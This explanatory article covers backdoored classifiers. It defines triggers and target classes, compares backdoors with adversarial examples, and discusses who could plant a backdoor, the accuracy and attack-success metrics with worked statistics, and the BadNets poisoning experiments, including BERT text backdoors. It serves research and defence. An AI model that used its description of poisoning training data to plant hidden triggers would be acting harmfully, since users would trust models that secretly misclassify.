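# Backdoored Classifiers: Normal on Clean Inputs, Wrong on Triggered Ones, and How Decision-Boundary Plots Show It

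## Classifiers, triggers and target classes

A backdoored classifier is a machine-learning model that labels ordinary inputs as a normal model would, but gives a label chosen by an attacker to any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have studied such models mostly in image recognition, where the trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a certain pair of glasses or a faint pattern blended into the whole picture. The model normally passes its owner's tests before it is put to use, because only the attacker knows which pattern to test for.

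### How a classifier divides its inputs

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Each input is a list of numbers, and each label comes from a finite list of classes. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so one can think of it as a single point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the classifier attaches a class to that point. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write a neural network as a function F that turns an input x into a vector of probabilities, one for each class. The label is the class with the highest probability:

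f(x) = arg maxᵢ Fᵢ(x)

A classifier gives every point in input space a label, even if the point doesn't look like any of the classes. The *decision region* of a class is the set of all inputs that get its label. The *decision boundary* is the surface where the label changes, which is where two classes tie for the highest probability. A digit classifier has ten regions that together fill the input space, so even an image of television static gets a digit label. Adding a bright dot to the corner of a handwritten 7 changes its label only if the dot moves the image across the boundary.

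The network's *parameters*, its weights and biases, determine the boundary. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds biases and applies a fixed non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations. Here, *features* means the activations of a late layer, which are the network's internal representation of the input. The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues took as their baseline turns 784 pixel values into 512 features just before the output, and those into ten probabilities. The layer sizes they describe add up to about 281,000 parameters. Two inputs can get the same label and still have quite different features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) built a detection method on that possibility in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They used the last hidden layer because earlier layers hold low-level detail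 that is less likely to reveal an attack.

To train a network, the trainer starts with a *training set* of inputs with known labels. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the known labels over the whole set. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the algorithm uses heuristics to find a good solution. Many parameter settings fit the training set about equally well but may label other inputs differently. To check whether the network generalises, the user counts its correct labels on a *test set* of labelled examples that were not used in training (some papers, including *BadNets*, use a validation set for this). The test set covers only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show how the network labels a 7 with a dot in the corner unless someone has included such pictures.

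### The stop sign and the sticker

The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained a backdoored network to classify American road signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. It was nearly as accurate as a normally trained network. But when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

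The note is a *trigger*, a pattern or transformation that switches on the hidden behaviour, and T(x) is the input x with the trigger applied. The photograph of the bare sign is a *clean input*, and the photograph with the note is a *triggered input*. The *source class* is the true class of the input that gets the trigger, here "stop", and the *target class* is the class the attacker wants assigned, here "speed limit". An attacker may want to misclassify triggered inputs from a single source class, as here, or may want triggered inputs of every class to be assigned to one target class, which is an *all-to-one attack*.

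The clean photograph x lies in the stop region. Adding the note moves it to a new point, T(x), by changing only the coordinates for the pixels under the note. In a sound classifier, T(x) should still lie in the stop region, since a stop sign with a note on it is still a stop sign. In the backdoored classifier, T(x) lies in the speed-limit region, as do the triggered versions of most other stop signs. The attacker has added to the target class a part of input space that no ordinary photograph occupies.

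A patch is the simplest kind of trigger. In the opening example of *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the trigger is a specific pair of reading glasses. A face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing them as one particular person, while a different pair has no effect. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four types of trigger: patches, patterns blended faintly over the image, natural attributes such as the glasses, and transformations such as a slight geometric warp. In some attacks, a second network generates a new pattern for each image. The notation T(x) covers all of these. A patch changes a few coordinates of x, while a warp may change nearly all of them slightly.

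Chen, Liu and colleagues take the word "backdoor" from ordinary software, where it means malicious code that lets an intruder in, for instance when they enter a secret password, while the program behaves normally for everyone else. A backdoored neural network behaves similarly, but it has no malicious lines of code for a programmer to find. Gu and colleagues point out that the obvious design would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first. Their attacker cannot add one because the user has prescribed the architecture, so the same set of weights has to classify clean inputs correctly and respond to the trigger.

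### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Backdoors are easily confused with adversarial examples, which have had more attention. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a finished model misclassifies it. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model, but studies it, through its parameters or through repeated queries, and computes an alteration that moves the input across an existing decision boundary. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a convenient pattern and then arranges for the model to respond to it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a difference in power, since the backdoor attacker can freely choose the trigger, whereas an adversarial perturbation is specific to the input, the model or both. However, the backdoor attacker must interfere with the model before it goes into service.

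Reusability is typical of backdoors but cannot define them, although it is often used to distinguish triggers from adversarial perturbations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Backdoor Learning* that adversarial attacks are often too slow for real-time use because the optimisation takes many queries. This is true of the usual kind, but an attacker can compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on most images, once and reuse it indefinitely. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that universal perturbations even carry over from one network architecture to another.

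Appearance can't show whether an attack relies on a backdoor either. The same taxonomy describes an attack in which black and white stickers on a road sign fool an unaltered classifier. A photograph of that sign and one of the sign with the Post-it note would look like examples of the same attack. The most direct way to tell them apart is to show the same pictures to an honestly trained model. In one of Gu and colleagues' comparisons, such a network correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square and 87.8% without it. The square alone slightly reduces accuracy, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, but it doesn't make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs unless someone has trained it to. Abbasi and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks that need both a tampered model and a computed perturbation, which can't usefully be assigned to just one of the two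 types.

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. It is the most common way to plant a backdoor, which is a property of the finished model, but people can also poison a model simply to make it less accurate. Li and colleagues observe that a user can easily catch this by measuring accuracy on some examples of their own. Poisoning aimed at a single class is usually detectable too. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training in which an attacker who poisons 10% of the training data gets one class misclassified 99% of the time. A validation set contains members of that class, so it would expose the failure. A third kind of poisoning makes the model err on a few unmodified inputs that the attacker picked in advance. It escapes the accuracy check much as a backdoor does, but it has no trigger, so the attacker cannot extend it to new inputs at will.

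A backdoor can be planted by poisoning the training data, through the source code, or through direct control of the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues include all three routes in their taxonomy, but they also write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That is right for backdoors planted by poisoning but too narrow as a definition.

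### Who could plant one

Li and colleagues distinguish three positions, which differ in how much of the process the attacker controls.

A data supplier controls some or all of the training examples, while the user picks the architecture, runs the training and owns the result. The supplier might be a malicious curator, a crowdworker paid to label pictures, or an insider on a company's data-collection team. Chen, Liu and colleagues study a particularly weak attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few dozen examples to some 600,000. They found that this was enough to plant a backdoor. The user's one advantage is that the altered examples are in the training set, where somebody could look for them.

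A hired trainer controls much more. Gu and colleagues describe a user who lacks the computing power to train a large network and sends an outside firm a description of the architecture and a training set. The firm returns the trained parameters. It may add examples, change the settings of the training algorithm or set parameters by hand, but it must keep to the architecture the user ordered, and the model must reach a target accuracy on a validation set that the firm never sees. A backdoored model with that architecture meets both conditions if it is accurate enough on clean inputs. The user can't find the backdoor by inspecting their own copy of the training set, because that copy contains no poisoned examples.

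A distributor of finished models controls everything up to the download, including the architecture, but not how the user prepares inputs for the model. Users often adapt such a model to their own task by training it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. An attacker can take advantage of an existing model's reputation. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) mentions that an attacker could infect a popular model and upload the altered copy to a public repository such as Hugging Face. If users can reach a model only through a remote interface, they cannot inspect or repair its parameters.

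Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker's capacities grow from the first position to the third while the defender's shrink, so an attack designed for a data supplier will also work for the other two. This is broadly right, except that a distributor whose model is later fine-tuned does not set its final parameters. Gu and colleagues found that retraining on Swedish signs greatly weakened their road-sign backdoor but did not remove it.

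*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) sorts the ways a backdoor can enter a model into six groups. One is collaborative learning, in which many participants train one model together and the server never sees their data. Flipping bits in the memory that stores a deployed model's weights can also plant a backdoor. Li and colleagues cite one case in which flipping 84 bits out of 88 million was enough.

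*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports that 48.1% of the practitioners it surveyed said they fine-tune models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. This is decent evidence that attackers have opportunities to plant backdoors, but it doesn't show how many models in circulation contain one.

### Origins, and the image sets that recur

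Li and colleagues credit *BadNets*, from August 2017, with the first backdoor attack in deep learning. That December, Chen, Liu and colleagues considered a much weaker attacker, who can only contribute data. Both papers dealt with images, as does most later work.

Four image sets are common in backdoor studies. The image sizes and image counts below come from Li and colleagues, while the class counts are for the full sets.

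| Image set | Contents | Image size in pixels | Training images | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Varies | 34,799 | 12,630 | 43 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 224 × 224, colour | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

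The training count for GTSRB appears to exclude some images that a common split reserves for validation, so other papers give a higher figure. Training on the full ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so many backdoor papers use a subset of its classes, and the number of classes varies between papers.

Results on one of these datasets may not carry over to another. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, while an ImageNet image, at the size given, has 150,528. MNIST also makes it unusually easy to find a trigger that never appears in clean images. Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner is dark in every clean image. Photograph datasets rarely have a spot that is blank in every image. Yellow squares, for example, occur on real streets, so a classifier that responds to a yellow square as its trigger has to distinguish the attacker's square from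 all the others.

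## What the criterion demands and how it is measured

A network that misreads a sign with a sticker on it may have a backdoor, but it may also be bad at reading signs in general, or the sticker may cause any network to misread it. The definition therefore has one condition for clean inputs and another for triggered inputs, and testing either properly requires comparing the network with a model that has no backdoor.

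### Two conditions

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, require a backdoor to have minimal impact on clean performance and to send triggered inputs reliably to a predefined target class. In symbols, let f be the backdoored model, f₀ a sound model for the same task, y the true class of x, and t the target class. Then:

P[f(x) = y] ≈ P[f₀(x) = y] for clean x

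P[f(T(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε for x with y ≠ t

P is the probability over ordinary inputs and ε is a small number. The second line follows *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), which defines a trigger as a transformation that produces the target label with at least the stated probability. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), which studies classifiers for tabular data such as census records, requires more strictly that f(T(x)) = t for every x. Many working attacks fail on a few per cent of inputs, so the probabilistic form is more useful.

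The second condition is too weak by itself, because T could replace the whole picture with a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and every sound classifier would then satisfy it. Abad and colleagues rule this out by requiring T(x) to lie within a small distance of x. This is easy to check for a blended trigger, T(x) = (1 − α)x + ατ, where τ is the attacker's pattern and pixel values run from 0 to 1, because no pixel can change by more than α. They concede that it isn't always possible to say under which distance a warp is a small change. A more general safeguard is to give the same triggered inputs to the sound model f₀. If f₀ also assigns them the target class, the trigger works without a backdoor.

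Some attacks have more than one target class. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) replaces t with a function φ(y) that gives the target for each true class, so its definition also covers an attack that makes the classifier label every digit as the next one up. If the attacker cares about only one source class, the second condition applies only to inputs from that class.

### The measures

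The test set has n inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, and m of these inputs are outside the target class. The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Clean accuracy: CA(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], summed over all n inputs

Accuracy drop: CA(f₀) − CA(f)

Attack success rate: ASR(f) = (1/m) Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = t], summed over the m inputs with yᵢ ≠ t

Baseline ASR: ASR(f₀), with the same T and the same m inputs

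A user who has one model and doesn't know the trigger can compute only the first of these four measures. The accuracy drop requires a clean model, the ASR requires the trigger, and the baseline ASR requires both. Researchers can report all four because they planted the backdoor.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their original class. Robust accuracy and the ASR can add up to less than 100%, because the model can also assign a triggered image to a third class. If a defender alters a backdoored sign classifier and its ASR falls from 99% to 1%, the model may now classify stop signs with the yellow note correctly, or it may classify them as warning signs. The ASR is the same in both cases. *BackdoorBench* therefore describes the defender's aim as restoring the correct class.

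### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes. A tester runs all of them through a clean model and a backdoored one, then adds the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class and runs those through both models.

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images labelled correctly, of 10,000 | 9,470 | 9,450 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 94.5% |
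| Triggered images assigned the target class, of 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| ASR | 1.0% (the baseline) | 99.0% |

These figures are made up but typical. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two accuracies for a clean CIFAR-10 network and one with a BadNets backdoor.

The accuracy drop is 0.2 points, or 20 images. That count is exact for this test set, but the tester wants to know how the models compare on images in general, and another 10,000 images would give slightly different accuracies. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.22 points for the clean model and 0.23 for the backdoored one. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.22² + 0.23²), or about 0.32 points. The drop is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. A 0.2-point drop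 would reach the customary threshold of 1.96 standard errors only with a test set of about 98,000 images.

A triggered image could also get into the test set by accident, such as a photograph of a sign with a yellow note on it. The backdoored model would get it wrong, but a tester already expects about 530 errors from a sound model of this kind, and one more lowers the accuracy by 0.01 points. It would take about 23 such images to lower it by one standard error. Someone who checked all the errors by hand might notice the note but would have no particular reason to suspect it.

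Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the losses are concentrated in one class. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, a 2022 paper on backdoors in semi-supervised learning, separately measures accuracy on clean inputs from the target class and requires it to stay high. If all 20 lost images in the example came from one class of 1,000, accuracy on that class would fall by 2 points. The standard error for a difference at that sample size is about 1.1 points, so the drop would be nearly twice the standard error. A tester who checked all ten classes would occasionally see a gap this large by chance, so it would justify a closer look but little more.

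The triggered-image results in the other half of the table can be read without such care, because the two models differ by 98 points and the standard error of each rate is about 0.1 points. A few dozen images would be enough to tell the models apart if the trigger were known.

Published papers sometimes describe a sizable drop in clean accuracy as small. Eggen and colleagues call the loss minimal across all their datasets. This is true of most of their vision transformers, some of which lost nothing. But their ResNet18, a standard image network, fell from 94% to 89% on CIFAR-10 in one case and from 93% to 84% on a set of tissue images in another. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would notice a 9-point loss, so such a model arguably fails the first condition, even if it fully meets the second.

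### Why target-class images stay out of the count

If "speed limit" is the target class, a model that gives this label to a speed-limit sign with a yellow note on it is correct. Including the image in the attack's successes would count a correct classification as a successful attack.

Suppose the attack in the example worked only half the time, moving 4,500 of the 9,000 images. If the tester also put the trigger on the 1,000 target-class images and the model labelled them all correctly, the count would be 5,500 of 10,000, and an ASR of 50% would read as 55%. In general, if the target class makes up a share q of the test set and all its triggered members keep their label, the reported figure is

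(1 − q) × ASR + q

If the attack success rate counts inputs that already belong to the target class, it overstates the attack's effect. With two equal classes, an attack that succeeds on 50% of the inputs from the other class would score 75%. In the census dataset that Tajalli, Koffas and Picek use, 76% of the records belong to one class, so a completely ineffective attack aimed at that class could score as much as 76%.

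Researchers differ on whether to exclude target-class inputs when they calculate the attack success rate (ASR). *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, and *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* count only test instances outside the target class. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, divides backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs and doesn't mention excluding any. Popovic and colleagues keep target-class inputs so that the denominator is the same whichever class is the target. They note that this makes little difference when the ASR is close to 100%, and in the example it would only change 99.0% to 99.1%.

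Including target-class images makes a large difference when the success rate is low. If the clean model still recognises 947 of the 1,000 triggered target-class images, the baseline rises from 1.0% to 10.4%. A model that a defender has successfully repaired would likewise appear to keep a tenth of its backdoor. The choice matters little for Popovic and colleagues, who search for triggers with very high success rates, but it would be a poor one for judging a defence. The problem doesn't arise when each class has a different class as its target, since no input then starts out in its target class.

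### Running the clean model on the same triggered images

Even with the right denominator, a high ASR doesn't prove that the backdoor caused the misclassifications. In the example, the clean model assigns 90 triggered images to the target class. If its 530 ordinary errors are spread evenly over the ten labels, about 53 of those images would have been put there without the trigger. The patch itself pushed the other 37 or so over the decision boundary, perhaps by covering something important.

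The baseline is far higher with some triggers. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested text classifiers with two kinds of trigger that are hard to spot because they add no odd words. One rewrites a sentence in a certain style, such as poetry or the Bible, and the other gives it a certain grammatical structure. For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered texts.

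| Task | Trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Inserted text (BadNets) | 8.9% | 100% |
| Film-review sentiment | Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% |
| Film-review sentiment | Poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% |
| Hate-speech detection | Poetic style | 88.6% | 90.0% |

All four rows are for BERT, a widely used language model. The 8.9% in the first row is probably little more than the ordinary error rate of a two-class task. In the last row, however, the poisoning added only 1.5 points to what the rewriting achieved by itself.

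Shen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, which any model may mislabel. They estimate that 21.1% of the poetic film reviews were of this kind. The second is that rewriting can change what a sentence means, so a negative review becomes positive and the "attacked" label is correct. In that case the problem is with T, because T(x) no longer belongs to the class of x.

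They propose reporting the difference between the two rates, which they call the attack success rate difference, or ASRD:

ASRD = |ASR(f) − ASR(f₀)|

Subtraction would be better than the absolute value, which would also give a high score to poisoning that made triggered texts less likely to be classified as the target class. In the ten-class example, the difference is 98 points.

However, the baseline limits how large the difference can be. If the baseline is 80%, a backdoor can add at most 20 points, so a small ASRD may only mean that little gain was possible. With a biblical style and a smaller relative of BERT, the film-review rate rose from 80.0% to 97.8%, which is only 17.8 points but 89% of the possible gain. In the hate-speech row, poisoning achieved only 13% of the possible gain. Shen and colleagues are right that most of the successes in both cases would have happened without the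 poisoning, but the first model clearly learned its trigger and the second hardly did, so it is safest to report the rates both with and without poisoning.

Image triggers also need to be tested on clean models. Eggen and colleagues compute their triggers by optimisation, so a trigger is partly an adversarial example and can fool a model with no backdoor. Over sixteen combinations of network, dataset and class pair, they report success rates of 0% to 96% on clean models, with nine above 50%, and 85% to 100% on backdoored models. One blood-cell trigger had no effect on the clean network and an 89% success rate on the backdoored one, while one tissue trigger went from 96% to 100%. Without the clean-model baseline, the tissue trigger would look like the better backdoor.

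Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, carry the comparison further by using all four combinations of clean or poisoned model with clean or triggered input. They don't count labels, but measure how far the model leans towards the target. For each combination they take the margin g, the model's raw score for the target class minus its raw score for the source class. Writing the model first and the input second, they split the total change in the margin into three parts:

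Trigger effect: g(clean, triggered) − g(clean, clean)

Weight effect: g(poisoned, clean) − g(clean, clean)

Interaction: [g(poisoned, triggered) − g(poisoned, clean)] − [g(clean, triggered) − g(clean, clean)]

A large trigger effect goes with a high baseline ASR. A large weight effect means that poisoning has changed how the model treats clean inputs, which may violate the first condition. The interaction is the remaining shift, which appears only when a poisoned model receives a triggered input, and "backdoor" should refer to this shift. In a language model that sorted news articles and was poisoned with relabelled training examples, the interaction made up between 86.6% and 97.0% of the total across three triggers. For a natural-phrase trigger, the margin rose by 18.7, of which the interaction contributed 18.2, the trigger 0.5 and the weights almost nothing.

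These measurements need a clean model, which a user may not have. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who has a single model from a third party and can't train another. They treat any trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR) as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to install the model in a car. But a high ASR doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor, since a universal adversarial perturbation could also achieve one on a clean model.

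### Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

The first condition compares two rates, so it does not measure which inputs each model gets right. In the example, the clean model makes 530 errors and the backdoored one makes 550. If the backdoored model repeats every mistake of the clean one and adds 20 of its own, they disagree on 20 images. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 530 + 550 = 1,080 images, more than a tenth of the test set. Their accuracies are 94.7% and 94.5% in both cases.

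Some definitions ask for more than equal accuracy. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues require the backdoored network to give the same output as the clean one on every input without the trigger. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek soften this to approximate equality on clean data. The natural measure for this stricter condition is the agreement rate:

Agreement(f, f₀) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = f₀(xᵢ)]

In the example it could be anything from 89.2% to 99.8%.

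Taken literally, the strict condition requires the two models' decision regions to coincide everywhere except on triggered inputs, even in the vast parts of input space that contain no photographs. No test set could confirm this. The condition also assumes that there is one clean model to compare with. When someone plants a backdoor by editing a finished network, as Eggen and colleagues do, the original network is the obvious choice. But no such original exists if the backdoor comes from poisoned training data. Even training twice on clean data, from different random starting weights, would produce two models that disagree on some images. It is more reasonable to require that the backdoored model disagree with a clean one about as often as two clean models disagree with each other.

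Disagreements also change the statistics. The figure of 0.32 points treated the two accuracies as independent, but both models labelled the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison makes use of this. Let b be the number of images that only the clean model gets right and c the number that only the backdoored model gets right. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. The accuracy drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n. In the example b − c is always 20, but b + c depends on how far the errors overlap:

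| Only clean model right (b) | Only backdoored model right (c) | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.04 points | 4.5 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.15 points | 1.3 |
| 550 | 530 | 0.33 points | 0.6 |

The same 0.2-point drop is overwhelming evidence of a real difference in the first row and no evidence in the third. Under McNemar's test, the drop is significant at the usual 5% level if b + c is below about 104. Running the test requires the individual predictions of both models, not just their totals.

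A statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two models on ordinary images wouldn't show that one has a backdoor, because a different random start or a slightly different training set could also cause it. A backdoored model could in principle agree with its clean counterpart on all 10,000 test images and still classify every triggered image as the target class.

### What "stealthiness" names

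Researchers agree fairly well on what clean accuracy is, but not on what it shows. *BITE* says it measures an attack's stealthiness "at the model level", because a backdoored model should behave like a benign one on clean inputs. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) calls high clean accuracy important for stealth. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* applies the term stealth to both overall accuracy and target-class accuracy. *CatBack* says high clean accuracy ensures an attack's stealthiness.

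Other papers use both clean accuracy and the ASR to measure whether the attack works, and measure stealth separately. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, list both under "attack efficacy" and test stealthiness by running three detection methods on the model. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, also from 2026, reports accuracy, ASR and "attack stealthiness" as three figures, but presents all three as evidence of effectiveness.

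In *3S-Attack* (2025) stealthiness belongs to the picture. One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and altered images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 40 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 levels per pixel, which few people would notice. Another measure, structural similarity (SSIM), is 1 for identical images. Neither measure involves the model, so an attack gets the same score whether or not the network learned the trigger.

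These usages are not interchangeable. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) found no positive correlation between how hard a trigger is to see in the image and how closely the model's internal handling of triggered data resembles its handling of clean data. The BadNets patch was easy to see but did well on the internal score. FTrojan, whose triggered images had a PSNR above 40 and an SSIM of 1.00, did worst on it. The paper introduced the internal score itself, so the ranking is tentative, but it is enough to show that an attack can be stealthy in one sense and not in another.

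Calling an attack "stealthy" in the narrower sense is defensible if the qualifier is stated. High clean accuracy does hide a backdoor from users who check only accuracy, as many do. *BITE* carefully keeps other kinds of stealth distinct by rating the naturalness and suspiciousness of its poisoned texts separately. Without that qualifier, a reader may take a 0.2-point accuracy drop as evidence that nobody could find the backdoor by other means. Tajalli and Picek, who co-wrote *CatBack*, also co-wrote *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which treats accuracy and ASR as measures of performance and assesses stealth by the traces an attack leaves elsewhere.

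Measuring stealth separately from attack success also helps identify attacks that leave few traces inside a model only because they failed to plant a working backdoor. Stealth figures are therefore informative only when the attack success rate (ASR) is well above its baseline.

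## How poisoned training examples teach the exception

An attacker who can only supply training examples cannot set a network's weights, so the network has to learn the hidden behaviour through ordinary training. In the usual attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a small number of training images and relabels them as the target class. The user, unaware of this, trains a network on the clean and poisoned images together.

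### An objective with two terms

Call the clean training examples D, the altered ones P and the network's parameters w, and let L be the total loss over a set of examples. A 2023 paper on trigger characteristics by Abad, Tajalli and others, which shares the title *SoK* with the review of defence evaluations, describes training as a search for the parameters that minimise a sum:

w* = arg min [L(D, w) + L(P, w)]

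Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, add two weights:

w*(β) = arg min [L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λ Ω(w)]

Training with β = 0 gives a clean model, and β = 1 gives the fully poisoned one. Ω(w) penalises large parameters, using a measure such as the sum of their squares, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is called *regularisation*, and it is used to keep a model from fitting its training set too closely. The training algorithm treats every example alike, so only someone who knows which examples are in P can write the loss as two terms.

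A small number of poisoned images can have a large effect on training. Suppose a network has already learned the clean task and is training on 9,900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. The usual loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. If p is 0.99 for each clean image, each has a loss of about 0.01, and together they add up to about 100. If p is 0.001 for each poisoned image, each has a loss of about 6.9, and together they add up to about 690, which is 87% of the total loss from 1% of the images.

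Learning to respond to the trigger takes one change to the weights, which lowers the loss on all 100 altered images and hardly affects the clean images, since they don't contain the trigger. Moving the boundary until ordinary 7s count as 1s would also lower the loss on the altered images, but would raise it on all the clean 7s. A large network could instead memorise the altered images one by one, but learning a single response to the trigger is much easier.

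In a linear classifier the separation can be exact. Suppose each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the trigger is one pixel that is 0 in every clean image and 1 in every altered one. On clean images that pixel contributes its weight times zero, so the clean loss doesn't depend on the weight. Only the altered examples and the regularisation determine it. Cinà and colleagues saw something close to this in a linear classifier trained to distinguish 7s from 1s. After poisoning, it had large weights in the bottom right corner, where they had put the trigger. In a deep network the two terms share most of their parameters, so the separation is only approximate.

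### The BadNets experiments of 2017

Gu and colleagues tested whether a standard digit network could learn such an exception without any added parts. Their baseline network labelled 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly. They tried two triggers, the single bright pixel in the corner and a small pattern of bright pixels. They picked training images at random, added triggered copies with false labels to the training set, and kept the originals.

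One series of attacks trained classifiers to label triggered images of one digit as another, covering all 90 ordered pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the baseline and sometimes slightly below it, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. Another attack trained the classifier to label each triggered digit as the next one, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. Its clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the baseline, and 0.56% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. Some of the attacks worked only after changes to the training settings, which a hired trainer can make but a data supplier cannot.

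Increasing the share of altered images made the attack more reliable but also raised the error on clean images. Gu and colleagues remark that the attack succeeded even when altered images made up "only 10%" of the training set, which is a large share by later standards.

The road-sign network was a detector, so it had to find the signs in a photograph before classifying them. Its training set had 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto stop signs, relabelled them as speed-limit signs, and trained one network for each trigger.

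| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | not given |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues comment on the averages, which are close to the baseline. But all three networks got worse at recognising speed-limit signs, the target class, and the bomb network's accuracy on them fell by 12 points. This is odd, because extra examples labelled "speed limit" should make a network more likely to give that label. With only one network per trigger, some of the loss may be due to chance. A user who checked each class separately would still have had reason to reject the bomb network.

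They also trained a network on triggered signs with randomly chosen wrong labels. Because the labels were random, the most the network could learn from them was to avoid the true class. It learned to do this well, and its accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. Its average accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Gu and colleagues looked inside the networks to see where the exception was stored. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign networks, perhaps because signs and stickers vary in size and angle. But three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of those networks were active only when the trigger was present.

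The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs because of those neurons. The user kept the convolutional layers and retrained the later layers from scratch on clean images of five categories of sign. The resulting network labelled 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly. A network adapted from an American network without a backdoor labelled 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered ones correctly. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network, compared with 2.5 points in the other.

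The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 25% drop. This matches only the network whose trigger-sensitive neurons Gu and colleagues amplified before the user retrained it. That network labelled 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, about 25 points below the network without a backdoor, but its accuracy on clean signs was also lower, at 68.3%.

In both versions, the user discarded the layers that turned the trigger into a particular label but kept neurons that detect yellow squares and disturb the new classification. The Swedish network made more mistakes on triggered signs but had no target class. The neurons survived partly because this kind of retraining doesn't change their layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a user retrained every layer.

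### What the false labels ask of the network

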